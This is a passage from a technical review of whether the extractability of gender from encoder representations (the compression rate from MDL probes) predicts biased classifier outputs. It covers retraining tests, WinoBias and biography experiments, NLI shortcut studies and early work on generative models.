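Subsampling lowered the correlation the most, and accuracy rose slightly. Scrubbing didn't help here and significantly increased the false positive gaps and the sufficiency score. One possible reason is that a layer trained without pronouns learns to put a lot of weight on weak clues to gender. If the test biographies still contained pronouns, those weights would have a large effect.

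Image classifiers behave similarly. In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) trained a network to tell waterbirds from landbirds in images where the background matched the type of bird 95% of the time. In the group of images where it did worst, the network was right 73.8% of the time, which rose to 93.7% when the researchers replaced the backgrounds of the test images with plain grey. So the network had learned to recognize the birds well, but its last layer relied too much on the background.

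Kirichenko and colleagues therefore retrained only the last layer, on a small set of images in which background and bird were unrelated. *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail* (2026) lists results for this method on a dataset of celebrity photographs. The method's accuracy for the worst group was 88.3%, compared with 43.4% for a standard classifier with the same architecture, though the two figures come from different studies.

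### The retraining test

The test for superficial debiasing reverses this procedure, by training the new layer on biased data:

1. Fine-tune an encoder and a classification layer together on debiased data, and measure the bias in the outputs.
2. Freeze the encoder and discard the layer.
3. Train a new layer on the original data, using the frozen encoder's representations.
4. Measure the bias in the outputs again.

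Orgad and colleagues also did this with encoders they had fine-tuned on the original data. These serve as a control because they had no debiased layer to lose, so any change in their bias comes from the retraining procedure. For biographies, they trained ten new layers on each of the 40 encoders, for a total of 400 classifiers. For coreference, they trained five per encoder, for a total of 200. A coreference system has to find the expressions that refer to people and then decide which refer to the same person, so the retrained part is more complicated than a single linear layer.

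In the earlier regressions, the debiasing strategy affected both the encoder and the classification layer, so differences in output bias could have come from either. After retraining, every classification layer for a given task has learned from the same biased data, so systematic differences between strategies must come from the encoders.

### How much bias returned

In this table, each arrow leads from the average before retraining to the average after it.

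| Strategy for biographies | *C* | True positive gaps, sum | True positive gaps, correlation | False positive gaps, sum | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.12 | 2.39 → 2.48 | 0.76 → 0.78 | 0.075 → 0.073 | 9.45 → 9.70 |
| Oversampling | 8.52 | 2.15 → 2.59 | 0.73 → 0.81 | 0.085 → 0.068 | 8.32 → 10.91 |
| Subsampling | 3.57 | 1.60 → 2.16 | 0.32 → 0.70 | 0.030 → 0.081 | 1.22 → 8.37 |
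| Scrubbing | 1.70 | 2.02 → 1.99 | 0.70 → 0.71 | 0.057 → 0.059 | 4.93 → 5.24 |

Retraining hardly changed the control, but it removed much of the benefit of subsampling. Subsampled models scored 8.23 lower than the control on sufficiency before retraining and only 1.33 lower afterwards, so they lost about 84% of their advantage. They also lost about 60% of their advantage on the sum of true positive gaps. Scrubbed models kept almost all of their advantage on sufficiency (4.52 before and 4.46 after).

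Oversampled models were slightly less biased than the control on most metrics before retraining, but more biased on several of them afterward, including sufficiency and both true positive metrics. This fits their high compression rate.

These figures come from the paper's appendix. A summary table in the main text gives different values after retraining, including sufficiency scores of 1.32 for subsampling and 0.81 for scrubbing, and a separation score of 2.56 for scrubbing. The 2.56 and 0.81 may be copying errors, because they are close to the appendix's standard deviations for sufficiency with subsampling (2.558) and with scrubbing (0.798). The appendix's values are also more consistent with the paper's conclusion that most of the improvement from subsampling was cosmetic.

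Less bias returned in coreference resolution:

| Strategy for coreference | *C* | F1 difference | True positive gaps, sum | Sufficiency | F1 on OntoNotes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.98 | 6.63 → 6.07 | 4.88 → 4.56 | 8.68 → 7.35 | 76.4 → 76.4 |
| Anonymization | 2.07 | 7.26 → 7.42 | 4.87 → 5.14 | 8.82 → 8.66 | 76.5 → 76.5 |
| Gender-swapped copies | 1.50 | 2.30 → 3.67 | 2.04 → 2.59 | 1.67 → 2.40 | 77.2 → 76.7 |
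| Both | 1.54 | 2.42 → 2.86 | 2.01 → 2.18 | 1.56 → 1.65 | 77.2 → 76.9 |

After retraining, models trained with gender-swapped copies alone kept 55% of their advantage over the control in F1 difference, and models trained with both strategies kept 76%. The encoders therefore account for a good part of the improvement. *C* doesn't indicate which group keeps more of its improvement, since the encoders trained with both strategies have a slightly higher compression rate but produced less bias after retraining.

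Orgad and colleagues also conclude that anonymization made the encoder more biased, and that retraining revealed this. After retraining, the anonymized models had a significantly larger F1 difference than the control. But most of the change came from the control, whose F1 difference fell by 0.56 points, while that of the anonymized models rose by only 0.16.

The compression rate (*C*) predicts the level of bias after retraining better than it predicts the increase from before to after. In the averages for biographies, sufficiency rose by 7.15 with subsampling (*C* = 3.57) but by only 2.58 with oversampling (*C* = 8.52), and *C* accounts for about 1% of the variation in the increase across the four strategies. The paper describes the amount of restored bias as predictable from the compression rate, which these averages don't support if "amount" means the increase. To find superficial debiasing,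 a researcher needs to measure both compression rate and output bias, because the warning sign is low output bias in a model whose representations still make gender easy to extract.

### How the regressions change

The next table shows how R² for *C* changed with retraining. It includes a replication on biographies with DeBERTa, another pre-trained encoder.

| Output metric | Biographies, RoBERTa | Biographies, DeBERTa | Coreference, RoBERTa |
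|---|---|---|---|
| F1 difference | – | – | 0.821 → 0.709 |
| True positive gaps, sum | 0.049 → 0.449 | 0.000 → 0.200 | 0.817 → 0.752 |
| False positive gaps, sum | 0.353 → 0.046 | 0.055 → 0.013 | 0.844 → 0.773 |
| Precision gaps, sum | 0.150 → 0.291 | 0.083 → 0.118 | 0.817 → 0.752 |
| Independence | 0.251 → 0.382 | 0.034 → 0.084 | 0.778 → 0.732 |
| Separation | 0.066 → 0.165 | 0.000 → 0.117 | 0.835 → 0.776 |
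| Sufficiency | 0.202 → 0.567 | 0.016 → 0.250 | 0.825 → 0.753 |
| True positive gaps, correlation | 0.046 → 0.304 | 0.023 → 0.120 | 0.222 → 0.006 |
| False positive gaps, correlation | 0.001 → 0.120 | 0.083 → 0.153 | 0.021 → 0.054 |
| Precision gaps, correlation | 0.004 → 0.063 | 0.065 → 0.004 | 0.223 → 0.008 |

For biographies with RoBERTa, R² rose for eight of the nine metrics, mainly because retraining moved the subsampled models much closer to the line through the other models.

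In coreference, the relationships between *C* and output bias were already strong before retraining, so they had less room to improve. They weakened slightly but stayed above 0.7.

The DeBERTa results are weaker than those for RoBERTa. R² rose for seven of nine metrics, but the highest value after retraining was 0.250, so *C* explains at most a quarter of the variation in any metric. R² also doesn't show whether a relationship is positive or negative, and Orgad and colleagues give no averages by strategy for DeBERTa. The DeBERTa results therefore support the finding that retraining strengthens the link between compression and output bias, but not the size of the effect in RoBERTa.

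CEAT accounts for at most 5% of the variation in any RoBERTa metric after retraining. In coreference, its R² for the F1 difference fell from 0.246 to 0.005. This drop is hard to explain because freezing the encoders leaves CEAT unchanged, and the strategy averages for CEAT and the F1 difference still correlate fairly well (R² of about 0.64). Judging by the published averages and standard deviations, R² across individual models should be about 0.2. Something may have gone wrong in matching CEAT scores to retrained models, so the comparison before retraining is a safer guide to how much better *C* is than CEAT.

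### How strong the evidence is

The models still form only four clusters after retraining, so the 400 classifiers aren't 400 independent tests of *C*. With one point per strategy, R² for sufficiency on biographies is about 0.76, compared with 0.567 for individual classifiers. But with only four points the p-value is about 0.13, so the pattern could easily be due to chance.

The experiment with the pre-trained encoder adds a fifth point. Its layer for the original biographies was trained in nearly the same way as the retrained layers, since in both cases a new linear layer learned from the biased data on top of a frozen encoder.

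| Frozen encoder | *C* | True positive gaps, sum | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned on scrubbed data | 1.70 | 1.99 | 5.24 |
| Fine-tuned on subsampled data | 3.57 | 2.16 | 8.37 |
| Fine-tuned on original data | 4.12 | 2.48 | 9.70 |
| Fine-tuned on oversampled data | 8.52 | 2.59 | 10.91 |
| Pre-trained only | 10.12 | 3.09 | 12.02 |

Both measures of output bias rise with *C* across the five points. R² is about 0.84 for sufficiency (p ≈ 0.03) and 0.87 for the sum of true positive gaps (p ≈ 0.02). For sufficiency, the fit is closer when compression is expressed in bits per label, with an R² of 0.96. These results are the paper's best support for the idea that classification layers trained on the same biased data produce more bias when gender is easier to extract.

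The fifth point has weaknesses, though. The layer on the pre-trained encoder was trained for 300 passes through the data, compared with 10 for the others, and it was less accurate (82.4%, against about 85 to 86%). An encoder that represents occupations less well may make the layer rely more on gender, whatever the value of *C*. These are also two favourable metrics out of nine, so the p-values somewhat overstate the evidence.

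If *C* and sufficiency were unrelated among biography classifiers trained with the same strategy but different random seeds, the published averages and standard deviations would imply an R² of about 0.35 across all 400 classifiers. The reported R² is 0.567, which suggests a correlation of roughly 0.5 within strategies. For coreference before retraining, the same kind of calculation allowed a within-strategy correlation of only 0.1 to 0.2.

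So *C* may reflect something about an encoder beyond how its developers trained it. But each seed also determined which biographies went into the test set, and Orgad and colleagues used that set for both the probe and the bias metrics. Quirks of a particular test set could therefore have affected both numbers.

### The exception for false positives

On biographies with RoBERTa, R² fell after retraining for only one metric, the sum of false positive gaps, from 0.353 to 0.046. R² for this metric also fell with DeBERTa. Subsampled models had the smallest false positive gaps before retraining (0.030) and the largest afterwards (0.081), even though their average *C* (3.57) was lower than the control's (4.12). Oversampled models had a higher *C* (8.52) than the control but smaller gaps after retraining (0.068 against 0.073).

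Orgad and colleagues suggest that subsampling leaves gender information in a form that a classification layer can ignore when trained on balanced data but use when trained on biased data. This explains why the gaps came back, but not why they ended up larger than in the control.

The difference between the retrained subsampled models and the control may be partly due to chance. Averaged over 28 occupations, the subsampled models' 0.081 is a gap of 0.29 percentage points, and the control's 0.073 is a gap of 0.26 points. The paper marks this difference as significant, but it is less than two standard errors if the ten encoders per strategy are the independent observations. The retrained subsampled models were also slightly less accurate than the control (85.3% against 85.9%), and when a model makes more mistakes, there are more false positives that can be unequally distributed.

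Another, more basic reason to expect exceptions is that two encoders with the same *C* can differ in which occupations the layer confuses with each other and how gender affects those confusions. The false positive gap depends on both. Orgad and colleagues similarly write that other factors, such as the link between a name and a profession, may influence some metrics without affecting the compression rate.

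### Reusing a debiased encoder

The retraining test is most relevant to developers who want to reuse an encoder. If a team debiased a classifier by subsampling and then shared only the encoder, training a new classification layer on the original biographies would restore most of the bias. Scrubbed encoders would be safer, as their low *C* would have indicated. Orgad and colleagues warn that reusing an encoder after superficial debiasing could cause unexpected bias in another task.

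They cite *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Jin, Barbieri and colleagues, 2020) as an example of such reuse. Jin and colleagues debiased RoBERTa on one dataset, replaced its classification layer, and fine-tuned the whole model on other data without further debiasing. For gender, they used adversarial training, which trains a second classifier to predict gender from the representations and trains the encoder to make that prediction fail. This targets the representations directly, whereas subsampling changes only the balance of the examples.

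In one experiment, Jin and colleagues split the biographies into two halves, debiased the model on one half and then fine-tuned it on the other:

| Training | Average true positive gap |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on the second half only | 13.83 |
| Fine-tuning on the first half, then on the second | 12.59 |
| Debiasing on the first half, then fine-tuning on the second | 11.99 |
| Debiasing on the second half directly | 9.61 |

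Starting from the debiased encoder reduced the gap by 1.84 points compared with fine-tuning on the second half only. Training on the first half accounts for 1.24 of those points, which leaves 0.60 for the debiasing. Each average covers three runs, and the standard deviation is about 0.5 for the two transferred models, so the 0.60-point effect is uncertain. Debiasing directly on the second half reduced the gap by 4.22 points.

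The results were less encouraging on a different task. Jin and colleagues trained an encoder on biographies, then fine-tuned it for coreference. The F1 difference on WinoBias was 10.54 points without debiasing and 9.27 with it, compared with 8.04 when they started from ordinary pre-trained RoBERTa. Debiasing therefore offset only part of the increase from training on biographies.

Unlike in the retraining test, the encoder in these models kept changing during the second round of training. Jin and colleagues tested whether freezing it would better preserve debiasing for hate speech and toxic language. With hate speech data from two online platforms, freezing reduced the gap in false positive rates from 42.7 to 37.7 in one direction of transfer but increased it from 18.0 to 25.0 in the other. For toxic language, it reduced accuracy on harmless tweets in African American English from 81.2% to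 64.8%. They suspect that a frozen encoder leaves the new layer too little to work with, so it relies on simple but misleading patterns. A retraining test with a frozen encoder may therefore overestimate or underestimate the bias that would return with full fine-tuning.

Full fine-tuning can also make the starting encoder matter much less. In *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*, Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022) added random noise to RoBERTa, debiased it, or replaced all its weights with random ones before fine-tuning it on scrubbed biographies. Even with fully random starting weights, the pattern of bias across occupations correlated at 0.93 with that of the ordinary model. In a regression, a 10% increase in the share of women in an occupation's training data was associated with a 6.5% rise in the ratio of women's true positive rate to men's, while a large change in the starting encoder's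 bias was associated with a change of only 0.5%.

Steed and colleagues measured the encoder's bias by the probabilities it gave to pronouns in sentences about occupations, not by *C*. They also found that balancing the training data had little effect, which seems to contradict the success of subsampling. However, their biographies were already scrubbed, and their main evidence is a correlation of 0.94 between the gaps with and without balancing. That correlation could be high even if balancing shrank all the gaps. *Downstream bias mitigation is all you need* (Baksi, Singh and Joshi, 2024) reports similar results with BERT, although deleting a further 75 words close to "he" and "she" in BERT's vector space did reduce bias.

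Debiasing the encoder before fine-tuning seems to achieve little by itself. In *How Far Can It Go?*, Tokpo, Delobelle and colleagues (2023) applied three published debiasing methods to BERT and ALBERT, and none significantly reduced true positive gaps after fine-tuning on biographies. They also trained a linear probe on gendered words such as "she" and "man" and tested it on stereotyped words such as "nurse" and "engineer". For ALBERT, one method barely reduced the probe's accuracy but greatly reduced its confidence.

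This could matter for *C*, because a probe that gives the right answers low probabilities needs more bits. But Tokpo and colleagues tested their probe on different kinds of words than it was trained on. The probe for *C* is trained on the same kind of examples it predicts, so it would probably recover some of the lost confidence.

Changing the representations can even make a new classification layer perform worse. *Rethinking Post-hoc Debiasing of Large Pretrained Models* (2026) describes an experiment with car images in which a linear classifier on unmodified features reached 38.7% accuracy for the worst group. Classifiers on features from three debiasing methods reached 3.2% to 11.3%.

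Many developers now adapt language models with prompts, which leave all the weights unchanged. *Bias after Prompting* (2025) measures gender bias in coreference resolution and reports correlations of at least 0.94 between the bias of pre-trained models and their bias after prompting. Bias from pre-training seems to persist much more under prompting than in the fine-tuning experiments of Steed and colleagues, although the two studies used different models and measures.

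None of these studies tested whether *C* predicts bias when an encoder moves to a new task. In the retraining test, the biographies used for the new layer come from the same dataset as those used for the probe. A developer who has the original data can train a new layer and measure the bias in its outputs directly. The compression rate would be more useful when the data for the next task aren't available yet, but its accuracy in that situation is unknown.

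### Models that keep their original layer

The retraining test doesn't change the assessment of a classifier that keeps its original layer. A biography model trained on subsampled data has a sufficiency score of 1.22 with its original layer and 8.37 with a new one. An employer who deploys the model unchanged should judge it by its outputs.

It's less clear whether such a model would stay fair. The original layer learned to give gender little weight on one dataset, and Orgad and colleagues didn't test whether the model would treat women and men as equally on biographies from another source, or after further training on new data.

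Hidden bias can affect decisions without a retrained classification layer if someone alters the representations directly. *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (2026) tested several open-weight language models on pairs of credit applications that differed only in names associated with race. The models' decisions were equal across groups, but the differences between the groups' representations grew from layer to layer. When the researchers shifted the representations towards one group, the decisions changed systematically, while shifting them the other way had little effect. So a model with equal outputs can still contain group information that can change its decisions, but an ordinary applicant or employer would not alter the representations by accident.

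## Whether the link holds for other data, other biases and other models

In all the regressions so far, the probe and the output tests used texts from the same dataset, the bias concerned gender, and the model was a small encoder that classifies text. The link between compression rate and biased outputs disappears when the probe uses a different dataset. It reverses for some biases unrelated to gender, and nobody seems to have tested it in models that generate text.

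### Probing the same models on different texts

Orgad and Belinkov repeated the regressions for occupation classifiers with one change. They still measured biased outputs on the biographies, but they calculated the compression rate from WinoBias sentences. For sufficiency, R² fell from 0.567 to 0.025, and the other metrics fell too:

| Output metric on biographies | R² with *C* from biographies | R² with *C* from WinoBias |
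|---|---|---|
| True positive gaps, sum | 0.449 | 0.002 |
| False positive gaps, sum | 0.046 | 0.008 |
| Precision gaps, sum | 0.291 | 0.000 |
| Independence | 0.382 | 0.005 |
| Separation | 0.165 | 0.001 |
| Sufficiency | 0.567 | 0.025 |
| True positive gaps, correlation | 0.304 | 0.022 |
| False positive gaps, correlation | 0.120 | 0.030 |
| Precision gaps, correlation | 0.063 | 0.013 |

The values for biographies match those that Orgad and colleagues obtained after retraining the classification layers, which was the more favourable case for *C*.

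Orgad and Belinkov conclude that the data for an intrinsic measure should be closely related to the task the model was trained on. But the probe's labels probably changed along with the texts. On biographies, the probe predicts a person's gender, whereas on WinoBias it predicted the stereotypical gender of a profession, if it worked as it did in the coreference experiments. The first can be easy to extract from an encoder's representations even when the second is hard. Pre-trained RoBERTa has a compression rate of only 0.96 on WinoBias, and if the occupation classifiers also stay close to 1, their rates vary too little to correlate with anything. Probing for people's gender in other texts, such as news profiles, would show whether the texts alone make a difference.

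The result also helps explain why *C* did better than CEAT, which could have been due to the compression method or to the texts and labels used with it. With WinoBias sentences, *C* accounts for at most 3% of the variation in any metric. CEAT, which uses Reddit sentences, accounted for at most 5% after retraining. So the compression method alone gives no advantage when the texts and labels don't fit the task.

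This limits the use of *C* for an encoder whose next task isn't known yet. The developer has to probe it on some other dataset, and the rate may then not predict bias in the outputs. Researchers can run intrinsic measures on almost any text, and Orgad and Belinkov suggest that this convenience may explain why the measures are so common. They reviewed 36 papers on reducing gender bias, and about a third didn't measure outputs on any task.

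### Matching the words in static embeddings

A similar mismatch may have hidden a link in static word embeddings. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues found that WEAT scores rarely correlated with biased outputs. Katô and Miyao (2024), in *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings*, point out that WEAT and the tests of biased outputs often measured different biases. For example, one WEAT word list is about mathematics and the arts, while WinoBias is about professions.

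They therefore took the words for the intrinsic test from the dataset for the output test. For WinoBias, they used its stereotypically male and female jobs and the pronouns "he", "him", "she" and "her". For hate speech detection, they looked for words that were unusually common in hateful tweets, words typical of tweets about men or women, and words typical of tweets that a statistical model classed as white or African American English.

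They lowered and raised the bias of the embeddings with the same two methods as Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues, producing 45 versions to compare. Besides WEAT, they tested the Relative Negative Sentiment Bias (RNSB), which is computed by training a small classifier on one set of words and applying it to another. The table gives the range of Spearman correlations, which compare rankings, across the two embedding algorithms and the three performance gaps (precision, recall and F1).

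| Output test | WEAT, matched words | RNSB, matched words | Both measures, standard WEAT words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coreference resolution (WinoBias) | 0.83 to 0.91 | 0.56 to 0.67 | −0.22 to 0.11 |
| Hate speech detection, gender | −0.14 to 0.33 | −0.17 to 0.26 | −0.25 to 0.24 |
| Hate speech detection, race | −0.23 to 0.24 | −0.15 to 0.29 | −0.17 to 0.24 |

Matching the words changed the correlation from almost none to strong for coreference, but made little difference for hate speech. Only one of the 24 correlations with matched words is significant at the 5% level, about what chance would produce.

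The contrast for coreference overstates how much better the matched test measures bias in an embedding, because Katô and Miyao matched the alterations as well. They altered the embeddings with an expanded list of job words when testing the job words, and with an expanded list of the standard WEAT words when testing those. The second alteration may have barely changed how the embeddings associate jobs with gender, so WinoBias scores would probably have changed little too. The experiment shows that changing this association in the embeddings changes coreference outputs. A fairer comparison of the word lists would test all of them on the same altered embeddings.

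Katô and Miyao note that RNSB resembles the compression rate, since both rely on a classifier. Yet RNSB did worse than WEAT, and embeddings with similar RNSB scores produced very different gaps on WinoBias. The RNSB classifier had only four pronouns to learn from, so this result is weak evidence about a probe trained on thousands of biographies. Still, using a classifier doesn't by itself make a measure better at predicting outputs.

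For hate speech, they suggest that a hateful word doesn't necessarily make a tweet hateful, so a test of single words misses much of what the system responds to. The coreference test WinoBias, by contrast, directly checks whether a system links a pronoun to a job, which is close to what the matched WEAT measures. They couldn't confirm this explanation, but coreference also gave the clearest link in the studies by Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues and by Orgad and colleagues. Coreference looks like an unusually favourable case, so results from it probably exaggerate how well intrinsic measures work on other tasks.

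A good WEAT score doesn't guarantee fair outputs. Embeddings with a matched WEAT score of zero still led to a gap of about 10 F1 points between pro-stereotypical and anti-stereotypical sentences.

### Shortcuts in language inference

Researchers also use "bias" for shortcuts that models learn from flawed datasets, and for this kind of bias the relationship between compression and outputs can reverse. Mendelson and Belinkov studied natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. In common training datasets, a second sentence that only repeats words from the first usually follows from it. Models learn to rely on this overlap and fail on counterexamples. For instance, "The lawyer thanked the judge" doesn't follow from "The judge thanked the lawyer", although both contain the same words.

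Mendelson and Belinkov trained BERT on two inference datasets, SNLI and MNLI, and on FEVER, where a model judges whether evidence supports a claim. They then trained linear probes to detect three features:

- Overlap means that every word of the second sentence also occurs in the first.
- Subsequence means that the words also occur in the same order.
- Negative words means that the second sentence or the claim contains a word such as "no", "never" or "didn't". In these datasets, such words often go with contradictions and false claims.

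The measure of output bias was accuracy on examples where the shortcut gives the wrong answer. For the overlap and subsequence shortcuts, these examples came from HANS, a dataset built for this purpose.

#### More robust models with higher compression rates

For overlap on MNLI, the pre-trained BERT had a compression rate of 1.9. Ordinary fine-tuning raised it to 3.2, and the fine-tuned model was right on only 38.9% of the counterexamples. Mendelson and Belinkov also trained eight debiased versions, which were all more accurate on the counterexamples (53.2% to 75.3%) and had higher compression rates (3.6 to 4.9). The version with the highest rate, 4.9, was right on 74.0%. A developer choosing among the fine-tuned models who followed the advice to trust the one with the lowest *C* would have picked the ordinary version, which relied on the shortcut most.

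Across the debiased versions, they correlated the compression rate with robustness, meaning the improvement in accuracy over the ordinary model:

| Feature | Training data | Debiased versions | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative words | SNLI | 6 | 0.757 |
| Negative words | MNLI | 7 | −0.257 |
| Negative words | FEVER | 7 | 0.289 |
| Overlap | SNLI | 7 | 0.752 |
| Overlap | MNLI | 8 | 0.358 |
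| Subsequence | SNLI | 7 | 0.672 |
| Subsequence | MNLI | 8 | 0.626 |

A positive correlation here means that less biased outputs go with a higher *C*, the opposite of what Orgad and colleagues found for gender. The one negative correlation, for negative words on MNLI, is not a real exception, because all seven debiased versions still had a higher *C* than the ordinary model (2.60 to 2.85, against 2.42), while their accuracy on the harder examples hardly changed (75.6% to 77.8%, against 76.7%). Three of the seven were slightly less accurate than the ordinary model, so debiasing made the shortcut easier to extract even when it didn't improve the outputs.

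With so few models, none of the seven correlations is significant at the usual 5% level, although 0.752 comes very close. The correlations also seem to leave out the ordinary model, which has low compression and low robustness in most of these tests. Adding it to the published averages for overlap on MNLI raises that correlation from 0.36 to about 0.66. For overlap on SNLI, however, two debiased versions went against the trend, with a lower *C* than the ordinary model (4.2 and 4.1, against 4.6) but higher accuracy on the counterexamples.

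#### Why the sign may reverse

The debiasing methods themselves offer one explanation. Oversampling, subsampling and scrubbing change the training data, while Mendelson and Belinkov used methods that change how much each example counts. First, a weak model learns the shortcut. The main model then pays less attention to examples that the weak model gets right. In one method, debiased focal loss, the main model minimizes

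$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(1-p_b)^{\gamma}\log p_m$$

where *p_b* and *p_m* are the probabilities that the weak model and the main model give to the correct answer. The number *γ* sets the strength of the debiasing. Suppose the weak model expects 90% of overlapping pairs to be cases where the second sentence follows, and it is right about that. With *γ* = 2, an ordinary pair gets a weight of 0.1² = 0.01 and a counterexample gets 0.9² = 0.81. The total weight of each kind among overlapping pairs then depends on *γ*:

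| *γ* | Pairs that follow (90%) | Counterexamples (10%) | What overlap now suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9 | 0.1 | The sentence follows, 9 to 1 |
| 1 | 0.09 | 0.09 | Nothing |
| 2 | 0.009 | 0.081 | The sentence doesn't follow, 9 to 1 |
| 3 | 0.0009 | 0.0729 | The sentence doesn't follow, 81 to 1 |

When *γ* is above 1, the method makes overlap useful as evidence for the opposite answer, so training encourages the encoder to represent it clearly. Consistent with this, the compression rate for overlap and subsequence rose when Mendelson and Belinkov raised *γ* from 1 to 4 and kept everything else the same. The accuracy figures can't rule out such a reversal because they cover only the counterexamples, and a model that always answered "doesn't follow" for overlapping pairs would get all of those right. Such a model would be biased in the other direction, like a classifier with a negative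 weight on gender.

The calculation can't explain all the results. The version with a *C* of 4.9 used *γ* = 1, and at that value overlap should suggest nothing unless the weak model was overconfident. Some of the other methods also work differently.

Mendelson and Belinkov considered whether debiased models learn more about language in general, which would make every feature easier to extract. They probed for nine linguistic properties, such as the tense of the main verb. The average *C* was slightly higher in the debiased models for all nine, but most of the differences were within the normal variation between runs. A general improvement could therefore explain only a small part of the rise in *C* for the shortcuts. They added that a more extractable shortcut isn't necessarily bad, since the information may help a model generalize.

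Word overlap is relevant to whether one sentence follows from another, so a good model should detect it and combine it with word order and grammar. Gender is rarely relevant to whether someone is a surgeon. Ordinary fine-tuning accordingly raised *C* for overlap and lowered it for gender in biographies. But the reversal also occurred for gender, where oversampling doubled *C* while slightly reducing most measures of output bias. The direction of the relationship between *C* and output bias seems to depend on whether a debiasing strategy removes a feature, makes it useless, or trains the model to correct for it.

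### Gender in other encoders, layer by layer

Zakizadeh and Pilehvar measured gender compression on the biographies in BERT, ALBERT, RoBERTa and Jina Embeddings, a family of encoders popular for document search. They probed every layer, whereas Orgad and colleagues probed only the vector that the classification layer reads. In the pre-trained models, gender became harder to extract over the early and middle layers, often harder than in an untrained copy, and then much easier towards the end. The final layer had the highest compression rate in every model. This layer matters most for search, because systems that match applicants to jobs usually compare texts by their final vectors.

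They also tested whether debiasing lowers these rates. Debiasing is effective by their definition if every layer satisfies

$$C_{\text{debiased}}\le\min\big(C_{\text{original}},\ C_{\text{untrained}}+\delta\big)$$

where *δ* is the threshold from their definition of bias. The method must therefore never make gender easier to extract, and it must bring every layer down to roughly the level of an untrained network.

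The most successful method was counterfactual data augmentation, which Zhao and colleagues had used to make their gender-swapped copies. Training BERT-large on such text from the start lowered the compression rate of its final layer from 23.08 to 11.98. Adding the same kind of training to an already trained model lowered the rate only to 20.34. Another method, dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, raised the rate from 23.47 to 24.63 when added to an already trained BERT-base.

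The drop in compression rate from 23.08 to 11.98 is a change from only 0.04 to 0.08 bits per label. At the lower rate, the representations still carry at least 0.92 of a possible 1 bit of information about each person's gender, so a classification layer could use gender almost as easily as before.

#### A limited comparison with outputs

Zakizadeh and Pilehvar didn't measure how differently their occupation classifiers treat women and men, so they have no regression to compare with those of Orgad and colleagues. They did run three benchmarks on the pre-trained models to check that debiasing had worked. These benchmarks are based on the probabilities a model gives to words and sentences. The ideal score is 100 for StereoSet and DiFair and 50 for CrowS-Pairs.

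| Model | *C*, final layer | StereoSet | DiFair | CrowS-Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-large | 23.08 | 64.0 | 58.7 | 55.3 |
| BERT-large, augmented text from the start | 11.98 | 70.6 | 84.3 | 53.8 |
| BERT-large, augmented text added later | 20.34 | 69.1 | 84.6 | 56.9 |
| BERT-base | 23.47 | 62.0 | 63.9 | 58.0 |
| BERT-base, dropout added later | 24.63 | 66.5 | 68.6 | 57.3 |

Two versions of BERT-large have almost the same scores on StereoSet and DiFair, but their compression rates are 11.98 and 20.34. Their CrowS-Pairs results fit the compression rates better, since only the version with the lower rate improved. With dropout, BERT-base improved on all three benchmarks, although its compression rate rose. Five models are too few to establish a correlation, and the benchmarks don't test any application, but these results show no sign of a close link.

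#### The drop after fine-tuning

When Zakizadeh and Pilehvar fine-tuned BERT-base, BERT-large and RoBERTa-base to predict occupations, gender compression dropped sharply, most of all in the final layers. In many cases it fell below that of randomly initialized networks given the same fine-tuning. The drop therefore isn't limited to the RoBERTa models that Orgad and colleagues studied.

They infer that much of the bias in fine-tuned classifiers may come from the classification layer, and recommend focusing debiasing there. The experiments with the frozen pre-trained encoder support this inference, but the retraining test showed that the encoder also affects bias. Representations can also still encode gender when their compression rate is below that of an untrained network. Orgad and colleagues' fine-tuned models, with a rate of 4.12, still contain at least 0.76 bits of information about each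 person's gender.

### Models that generate text

Zakizadeh and Pilehvar left generative models to future work, and as of December 2026 no published study appears to have tested whether compression rate predicts bias in the outputs of these models. The earlier results may not carry over. In the retraining test, *C* was informative because every new classification layer learned from the same biased data, and a model that answers prompts usually has no such layer. It may also have learned in training to ignore gender in decisions without gender becoming any harder to extract. Other internal measures have given mixed results.

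#### Names and writing style

The gender of a name can be readable inside a model without visibly affecting the text it writes. In *It's How You Ask*, Van Koevering and Field (2026) collected 427 real requests for help with emails, job applications and resignation letters. They had GPT-4 rewrite each request in two styles, one more direct and the other with more features that linguists associate with women's writing, such as hedges ("maybe"), tag questions ("isn't it?") and "we" instead of "I". They also added an instruction to sign off with a common woman's or man's name.

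The style of the request affected the responses, but the gender of the name had no significant effect on any of the six measures of length and complexity. For job applications, responses to requests in the style associated with women had an average readability score of about 34, where higher means simpler text, compared with about 31 for direct requests. Changing the name moved the score by less than one point.

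They then trained linear probes on the internal vectors of Llama-3.2-3B, a small open-weight model. The probes identified the style of the request with up to 98.8% accuracy and the gender of the name with up to 71.7%. The study scored the probes by accuracy rather than codelength, but if a probe were equally confident about every example, these accuracies would correspond to compression rates of at most about 11 for style and 1.2 for gender.

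The name result shows that information can be extractable without affecting outputs. Style was easier to extract than names and did affect outputs, as the link with *C* would predict, but two attributes are far too few to test that link. The low accuracy for names may also be an artefact of averaging, because the probe received an average over all the words of a request, and a name is only one of those words, while style affects many.

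The study may have measured representations and outputs in different models. Van Koevering and Field state that their output results come from GPT-4 unless they say otherwise, and they name no other model for the experiment with names. They could read the gender of a name in Llama's representations, but it is uncertain whether Llama also ignores that gender in its outputs. For style, they have more direct evidence from Llama. Adding the difference between the two styles to its fifth layer made its writing more hesitant, though larger amounts produced gibberish.

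#### Associations and decisions

A model can also have a strong stereotype without applying it in its decisions. *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (Abdullah X, 2026) asked eight current models how likely people with certain Chilean surnames were to have gone to prestigious schools and universities, then had the same models score applicants for jobs, university places, fellowships and legal aid who differed only in surname. Gemini 3.6 Flash gave upper-class surnames 62 percentage points more probability of a high-status education than common surnames, but its decisions hardly differed between the two groups.

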